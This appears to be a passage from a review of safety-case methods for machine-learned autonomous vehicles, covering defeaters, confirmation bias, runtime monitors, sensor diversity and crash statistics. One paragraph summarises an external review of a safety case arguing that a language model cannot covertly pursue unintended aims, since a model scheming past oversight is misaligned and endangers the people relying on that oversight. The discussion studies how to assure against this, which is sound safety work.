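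The evidence suggested for this template is mostly plans, procedures and minutes. These can show that an organisation is ready to notice a problem, but they give little idea of how quickly it would notice one.

### Defeaters and the traceability example

Each template comes with defeaters, which either undercut a claim (cast doubt on it) or rebut it (support its opposite). Finding that the delivery cart's "wet" test track had dried out would undercut the claim that the cart stops within 6 metres on wet tarmac. A recorded stop of 7 metres on wet tarmac would rebut it.

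Bloomfield and colleagues start with a claim and the team's confidence in it, attach the defeaters, and then derive a revised level of confidence. They describe how to derive it as a research topic. In many cases, the team would simply judge that the remaining doubts were no longer significant.

The main example concerns the claim that the requirements are well-defined. A review by qualified staff produces the defeater that engineers can trace a requirement to training images and test cases, but not to the parts of the neural network that fulfil it. They therefore can't show that the network meets the requirement in general.

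The paper offers two remedies. One is to link more tests and simulations to the requirement and show that the system passes them. The other is to state more clearly in the requirement which cases the system can and can't detect. For example, a team might narrow "detects pedestrians" to "detects standing pedestrians within 30 metres in daylight". The defeater then becomes an ordinary claim supported by evidence.

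Extra tests make it less likely that the network has a common fault, but they don't show which cases the network covers, whereas reading the code can show this for conventional software. A narrower requirement is easier to support, but people will still lie down or walk about at night, so somebody has to keep the vehicle away from them or add another way to detect them. The authors acknowledge that a remedy may reduce a doubt without removing it, and say that the team must explain any new limits clearly to the duty holder and the users.

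### What the workshops could establish

Bloomfield and colleagues gathered many of the defeaters at their two workshops, one on requirements in June 2020 and one in July on sensors and the monitors that check them. Bloomfield (2021) says in a talk, *Assurance 2.0*, that participants in the second workshop met online, heard a briefing and wrote down doubts in silence before discussing them. They then grouped the issues and decided how to deal with each.

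The resulting table for requirements lists eighteen defeaters. Some are technical, such as the difficulty of deriving test cases, while others concern contracts or a shortage of expertise. The authors remark that all of them were already represented somewhere in the overall case, which they say gives "some assurance in the overall structure".

Assigning doubts to parts of the templates gives very little assurance that the case is complete, because the categories are so broad that almost any doubt will fit. One of the eighteen doubts is that ML makes the general problems of requirements engineering worse, and the authors assign it to all parts of the requirements template. Another is that a person checking a machine's decision may be swayed by it. The authors assign this one partly to a human factors case, which they had not written. Somebody still has to answer each doubt, even when it has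 a proper place in the argument.

A better test would have separate groups look for defeaters without seeing each other's lists. The more the lists overlapped, the fewer doubts such people would probably have left to find, although the groups could share a blind spot.

The authors left both human factors and the assurance of ML platforms to later work. They thought that largely traditional methods could deal with the platforms, but that human factors would need an analysis of what operators do and how they work with the machine.

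### The confirmation bias objection

A team that wants approval for its system may not look hard for reasons to withhold it. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who examined safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is probably the best-known critic on this point. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises her objections. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to seek supporting evidence and ignore the rest. They often write the case after finishing the design, when it can no longer influence the system, and they may treat it as paperwork.

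The British inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 found all of these problems in practice. As Hawkins recounts, its author, Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Haddon-Cave also concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss, so the inquiry supports both Leveson's warning and the use of safety cases.

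Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) defend safety cases and reject the premise that engineers only ever write them at the end of development, but they regard confirmation bias as a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias. A message on a system safety mailing list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), disputes the term and restates Leveson's point as the claim that people are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe under a safety case regime than when they apply prescribed measures and tick them off. Whether that is true is the important question for a regulator, and answering it requires examining failures under prescribed measures as well as examples of bad safety cases.

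One reply is that much of the evidence comes from people who were looking for danger. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) makes this point about arguments built on hazard analyses, and it also applies to the Dstl hazard template. But looking for danger protects the evidence from bias better than it protects the argument, since a biased team can still choose which findings to emphasise.

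Defeaters are a more direct reply, because the team has to write down its doubts. A team can go further and build a counter-case, a full argument that the claim is false. The Dstl report only partly adopts this reply. Bloomfield and colleagues mention counter-cases briefly and treat other methods of reducing cognitive and organisational bias as out of scope.

Writing down doubts can also become a formality. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why the team included or dismissed each one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that an organisation that appoints an "official dissident" may turn criticism into one more step in its process. Hawkins thinks existing notations are good enough and proposes a better procedure, in which the team challenges each level of the argument before writing the next and independent reviewers examine the result.

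### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and John Rushby, of the American research institute SRI, set out a wider method centred on the search for defeaters in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which the Dstl team used as background for the templates. Under this method, a case should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to deploy the system.

In the 2021 talk, Bloomfield described three perspectives on confidence: the positive support for the claims, how thoroughly the team has investigated doubts, and the risk from the doubts that remain. A team may accept a tiny doubt, but it must consider whether several small ones add up, and must quantify any significant one. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until the team has either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

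The method also includes a measure of how well evidence separates a claim from its opposite. If E is the evidence and C the claim, the measure is

(P(E | C true) − P(E | C false)) ÷ (P(E | C true) + P(E | C false)).

Suppose a good detector has a 95% chance of passing a test. If a bad detector has a 60% chance, a pass scores only (0.95 − 0.60) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or 0.23. If a bad detector has a 5% chance, a pass scores 0.90. To calculate the score, the team has to imagine that its detector is bad and estimate how likely it would be to pass anyway, which directly counters confirmation bias. But the probabilities are usually guesses, and the same bias can affect them.

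In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Google DeepMind's argument that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One premise was that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, because ordinary oversight prevents people from doing severe harm. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and, following Leveson's advice, set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy.

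The reviewers soon found counterexamples to the premise. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, even though nobody had concealed anything. They also built three counter-cases, against DeepMind's reliance on behavioural tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the product without evidence about the organisation. They found weighing the evidence useful as an exercise, but judged the probabilities too subjective to report as numbers.

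This was a single review with no comparison group using another approach, and the review team included an inventor of the method. Still, the team found substantive problems that the developer's own list of defeaters had not resolved. This suggests that defeaters best address Leveson's criticism when outsiders look for them, which is a stronger safeguard than the Dstl templates require.

### Other frameworks and later use

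AMLAS, a related framework that Hawkins and other York researchers published in 2021, is narrower. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes it as combining a process with argument patterns to show that an ML component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. AMLAS could therefore supply the detail on ML components in a whole-vehicle argument like the one in the Dstl report.

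Wagner and Carlan's own framework, from the American firm Edge Case Research, is broader. Its three main claims are that the organisation has a sound safety culture, that it engineered the vehicle rigorously, and that it operates the vehicle safely. The last two roughly match the Dstl report's split between deployment and later service, but the first gives the organisation a more prominent place. The framework also attaches measurable indicators, such as the rate at which the vehicle's perception fails, to claims. If an indicator crosses its limit in service, the company must investigate and may have to ground the fleet. This would help with the Dstl adaptation template's heavy reliance on procedures. However, the framework did not yet cover cybersecurity, and the firm published the upper levels of the argument but kept its templates for the supporting documents private.

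Bloomfield and colleagues reported that a wide audience had received their templates well. They planned to validate the templates further by applying them to a specific autonomous vehicle. This would test whether a project can collect the evidence at a reasonable cost, which a workshop cannot establish.

The templates have since influenced research on other kinds of AI. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call them "influential", but say that existing templates cover too few types of claim, argument and evidence. They also point out that developers discover many of a general-purpose model's abilities only after training it. The Dstl argument begins with requirements that capture safety. Developers can write these for a transport vehicle with a known job and terrain, but doing so is much harder for a model whose abilities they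 don't yet know.

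## The templates for safety monitors and machine-learned sensors

When engineers can't show that an ML component is trustworthy enough, they can design the vehicle to depend on it less. A safety monitor is a simpler subsystem that watches the ML component and acts when the vehicle nears an unsafe state. Nuclear plants have such protection systems, and most trading venues have similar mechanisms to prevent extreme price movements. The Dstl report has one template for a monitor and another for the ML sensor it watches.

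### How the monitor works

The monitor consists of guards and a recovery function. Each guard checks the ML sensor's surroundings, health or behaviour. When a guard detects a problem, the recovery function might slow the vehicle, switch to other sensors, stop or return to the starting point. In their example, Bloomfield and colleagues confine ML to the sensor so engineers can verify everything else by conventional methods.

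This design is feasible only if engineers can define an operating region that is both safe and useful, in terms that are easier to assure than the ML itself. The imaginary delivery cart might be safe if restricted to daylight, dry weather and an empty site, but it would then make few deliveries. The monitor must also detect that the cart is leaving the region early enough to act. At 20 km/h the cart needs about 5.5 metres to stop, and a one-second delay in reacting doubles that distance.

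A guard can also be too sensitive. Repeated emergency stops make a vehicle less useful and may endanger the traffic behind it, and an attacker could provoke them with images designed to lower the sensor's confidence. But a less sensitive guard misses more real problems. Engineers therefore have to analyse the whole vehicle to set the threshold, because they can't judge how dangerous an unnecessary stop is from the sensor's performance alone.

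### The three guards

An *environment guard* checks for conditions in which the ML component is known to perform badly. Some are easy to measure, such as when it is too dark for a drone's camera, which a photocell can detect. Others are subtle, such as a scene that differs from the training images, but not in any single measurable way.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest learned confidence for subtle differences. The network outputs a confidence value c, between 0 and 1, alongside its prediction P. During training, the algorithm scores the blend cP + (1 − c)T instead of P, where T is the correct answer. A low c moves a bad prediction towards the correct answer. To stop the network from always outputting a low c, the algorithm adds a penalty that grows as c falls.

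Suppose an image contains a pedestrian, but the network gives this a probability of only 0.2. Let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, and the penalty be −ln c, where c is the confidence. With full confidence, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and the penalty is zero. With c at 0.5, the blended probability is 0.6, and the loss plus the penalty is 0.51 + 0.69, or 1.20, so training favours lower confidence. If the network had given the pedestrian a probability of 0.95, lowering c to 0.5 would have raised the total from 0.05 to 0.72.

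In service, the guard reacts when c falls below a threshold. In experiments, low values of c were effective at picking out images unlike the training data. But c is not a probability, so engineers have to find the threshold by testing, and repeat this whenever they retrain the network. The same network produces the prediction and the confidence, so one fault could corrupt both.

A *health guard* looks for signs that the ML component is under stress. Attribution-based confidence does this by testing whether small changes to an image would change its label. The algorithm first estimates each feature's attribution, which is its contribution to the network's output. It then makes altered copies of the image, randomly replacing features in each copy with a baseline value, such as zero. The probability of replacing a feature is proportional to its attribution or, in the report's appendix, to its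 attribution divided by its value. The confidence is the share of copies that keep the original label, so it is 0.7 if 70 of 100 copies are still labelled "pedestrian". Concentrating on influential features saves time, because an image has too many features to test them all.

This method suits a health guard because it measures how easily the network's output changes. It is less suitable for detecting a strange environment, where the network may consistently give the same wrong output. A detector that was never trained on horses might label a horse and rider as a cyclist in all 100 copies. Learned confidence has a better chance of detecting this because its value tends to fall on unfamiliar images.

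Neither method is likely to detect a confident, stable mistake about a familiar kind of scene. If the people who labelled the training images had consistently left out wheelchair users, the network could learn to ignore them with high confidence. Object detectors also attach confidence only to the boxes they draw, so the guard has no confidence value to check for a pedestrian without a box.

The report's other candidates also have problems. YOLO's built-in confidence combines the chance that an object is present with how well the box fits it, so a value of 50% could mean a perfect box around an object that may not exist or a poor box around one that certainly does. Conformal prediction compares a new image with earlier labelled examples and returns a set of plausible labels. An empty set is a useful warning that the image is strange. However, the method guarantees that the set will usually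 contain the right label only if new images come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, which is what an environment guard is supposed to check.

A *behaviour guard* compares inputs and outputs with known limits, such as a lower maximum speed in bad weather. It works best at vehicle level, where engineers know the normal values. It is harder to apply directly to an object detector, whose output can change greatly after a small change in the image. If both outputs are within the limits, the guard won't react.

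One way to choose a confidence threshold is to compare the share of images the network classifies confidently and correctly with the share it classifies confidently but wrongly. On a set of German traffic signs, some methods classified more than 80% of images confidently and correctly, and less than 0.1% confidently but wrongly. At 20 images a second, a 0.1% error rate would still mean a confident mistake every 50 seconds on average, although many such mistakes would be harmless.

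### Diversity and common-cause failure

Another sensor can catch errors that the guards miss, provided that it doesn't make the same errors. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of five independent sensors that vote, each with a recall of 0.9, meaning that it detects 90% of the objects it should. The chance that at least three of them detect a given object is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991.

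Now suppose that 5% of objects are of a kind missing from all the training data, and that all five sensors miss them. To keep its overall recall of 0.9, each sensor must detect 0.9 ÷ 0.95, or 94.7%, of the other objects. A majority then detects 99.87% of those, so the overall recall is 0.95 × 0.9987, or about 0.949. The share of missed objects has risen from 0.9% to 5.1%, although each sensor's recall is unchanged.

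The report gives the same 0.991 for the majority's precision, which is the share of reported objects that are real. Precision also depends on how common the objects are. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm in 10% of the images without an object. If half of all images contain an object, each sensor has a precision of 0.9 and the majority has 0.991. If only 1% contain one, the majority's precision falls to about 0.54, because there are almost as many false alarms from the empty images as real detections.

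Diversity means using components that differ enough to make shared failures less likely. TIGARS Topic Note 6, which Bloomfield and colleagues wrote with Peter Popov of City, University of London, reviews experiments on conventional software, including a NASA-funded study of missile detection and a programming competition with thousands of entrants. On average, adding a second, separately written program made failure 10 to 100 times less likely. If one program fails once in 10,000 uses, a pair would fail once in 100,000 to a million uses, rather than the once in 100 million expected if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are inherently difficult, so different programmers make similar mistakes.

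Difficult images may cause the same problem for ML sensors, and even for one sensor over time. One pedestrian tracker in the Dstl report's survey had a recall of 75.6%, but it followed 21.9% of people for less than a fifth of the time they were in view. If its misses had been independent from one video frame to the next, it would have lost hardly anyone for long.

The golf cart in TIGARS measured distance with both a stereo camera and LiDAR. Majority voting can't resolve a disagreement between two channels, so the team trusted the LiDAR more and used the camera as a check. They also tried diversity on the model car, where one network classified the track as a straight or a corner and passed control to a specialist network. This performed significantly better than a single network in offline tests, but the first network sometimes selected the wrong specialist.

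Retraining can undo the benefits of diversity. The TIGARS team trained a network to recognise attacks in computer traffic and tested it on 170,603 sessions. Retraining with more data raised its accuracy from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that the original had classified correctly. These "regression faults" made up less than 0.5% of the test set, but in a vehicle they might include cases where the camera had been compensating for the LiDAR's errors. The team did not test this, and the experiment did not involve vehicles, but it shows why average accuracy isn't enough when one component has to compensate for another.

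Topic Note 6 recommends diversity in manufacturers, training data, network designs and development tools, with separate teams for development and testing. It also warns that extra components add complexity and give attackers more to target.

The Dstl report also suggests that the vehicle keep a model of its surroundings and compare each sensor's output with the model's predictions. If only the front cameras' output differs from the predictions, the sun may be dazzling them. If most sensors' output differs, the world has probably changed. When the vehicle can't tell whether an object is a cyclist or a pedestrian, it can allow for both possibilities and choose an action that is safe for either. This approach relaxes the demands on individual sensors, but an object that none of them can recognise may still be missing from the model.

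### The case for the sensor

The sensor template separates object recognition from properties such as resistance to heat and damp, which engineers can test conventionally. The claim that the sensor recognises objects well enough then rests on evidence from its development and trials.

For development, the team argues that the algorithm suits the task, the tools are trustworthy, the data are adequate and competent people followed a sound training process. Possible defeaters include poisoned data, biased data and overtraining, where the network fits its training images too closely. For trials, the team combines simulated and real tests and must consider whether they included enough rare and dangerous situations. Development evidence provides initial confidence, which the trials raise or lower. A side claim, which Bloomfield and colleagues call "extremely important and technically challenging",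 must justify how the team combines the two kinds of evidence.

Part of the difficulty is that the evidence comes from four settings: general benchmarks, the developer's own tests, simulation and the real environment. Each uses different measures, and a good result in one may not hold in another. The report cites a traffic light detector based on YOLO whose average precision, a score combining precision and recall, was 0.85 on German images but 0.51 on American ones. When researchers added satellite positioning and a map of the lights, the system correctly identified 96% of red lights within 100 metres. Most of its errors were missed lights, which a vehicle with a map could treat as red.

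In early 2021, the best average recall on COCO, a widely used set of labelled images, was 0.69, even with 100 guesses allowed per image. Bloomfield and colleagues thought this probably fell short of what a vehicle relying only on such a detector would need by at least a factor of ten. Those scores are now out of date, but developers still have to convert a benchmark score into a rate of dangerous failures, and the report lists the lack of validated models for doing so as a defeater.

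### Disengagements and failure-free miles

One alternative is to measure the whole vehicle. California requires companies testing on public roads to report every disengagement, meaning each time a human driver takes over or the system gives up control. The lowest rate in 2019 was 76 per million miles, down from 195 in 2016. The Dstl report uses such data to derive an example claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles with 95% confidence, which in effect counts every disengagement as a crash. It gives the crash rate for human drivers as about 2 per million miles in one place and 4.7 in another. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The higher figure may count the vehicles involved, so that a two-car collision counts twice.

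Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. Google's simulations suggested that about one in five manual disengagements would have. The disengagement rate also depends on the roads, the driver's trust in the vehicle and what the company chooses to report. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that using disengagements as a measure of safety could encourage companies to reduce disengagements instead of making their vehicles safer.

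Crashes and deaths are more direct measures, but demonstrating a low rate of either takes many miles. As in the TIGARS estimate, showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below p per mile takes about 3/p miles without a failure. Showing a rate below 2.1 crashes per million miles therefore takes about 1.4 million miles without a crash. For deaths, Zhao and colleagues use the 2013 American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, which requires 275 million miles without a death. The TIGARS figure of 1 to 1.5 billion miles was higher because it assumed a much lower human fatality rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a rate of 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, so 275 million seems the better estimate for the United States.

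Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce this burden by including what engineers knew before the road tests. Suppose they have confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious target ε. Many probability distributions are consistent with that belief, and the method chooses the one that gives the lowest final confidence. If no failures occur, the worst case places probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, the rate they want to rule out. After n miles, their confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then approximately

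θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Zhao and colleagues set ε at a hundredth of the human fatality rate. With θ at 0.9, reaching 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver takes 69 million miles without a death. With θ at 0.1, it takes 476 million, more than the classical method requires.

The method makes conservative assumptions about everything except θ. An assessor who starts out wrongly 90% sure will be wrongly 95% sure after 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a high θ could come from simple, verifiable safety subsystems, so a well-verified monitor might save a developer hundreds of millions of test miles. Less demanding uses also require far fewer test miles. For an inspection robot with a target of one failure in 10,000 miles and θ at 0.9, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles would support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 miles.

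These calculations assume that the failure rate is constant and that each mile is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to assessors who doubt that independence. Software updates are a more practical problem. Bloomfield and colleagues think that transferring evidence from an old version of an ML component to a new one is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain exactly what has changed. Statistical models can forecast the trend in disengagements, but each version would still need some road testing.

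### Crash data from driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now has enough driverless miles for direct comparisons with human drivers. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, published *Rise of the machines*, which compares crashes serious enough that a driver would typically report them to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars were involved in 1.28 such crashes per million miles in four cities, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is 68% fewer. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) puts Waymo's distance at 50 million miles, which implies about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

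Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the robotaxis had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Their crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than human drivers', though the sample there was small. Overall, they had 81% fewer injury crashes.

Other studies have found similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a peer-reviewed comparison, led by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano, that covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the study's headline results as 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million miles. In that study,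 Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer cars explain little of its advantage.

These studies strongly support the claim that Waymo's driverless cars have crashed less often per mile than human drivers in the cities and years studied. IIHS limits its results to those cars, and its president described them as safer "on a limited scale" in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The variation between Phoenix and San Francisco is a reason not to assume the same benefit in a new city, let alone for another company's vehicle or a military transporter on grass.

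The evidence about deaths is weaker. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the 275 million required in the classical calculation. But that calculation assumes no fatal crashes and no changes in the software or driving conditions. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes causing "serious injury or worse", but this figure can't be used to establish the fatality rate because it combines deaths with injuries.

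Low crash rates cannot show that a particular camera or guard meets its requirements, because other parts of the vehicle may have compensated for its errors. Waymo describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its system is ready. The developer of a new vehicle has no such data and must justify the first driverless miles with evidence from development and supervised trials.
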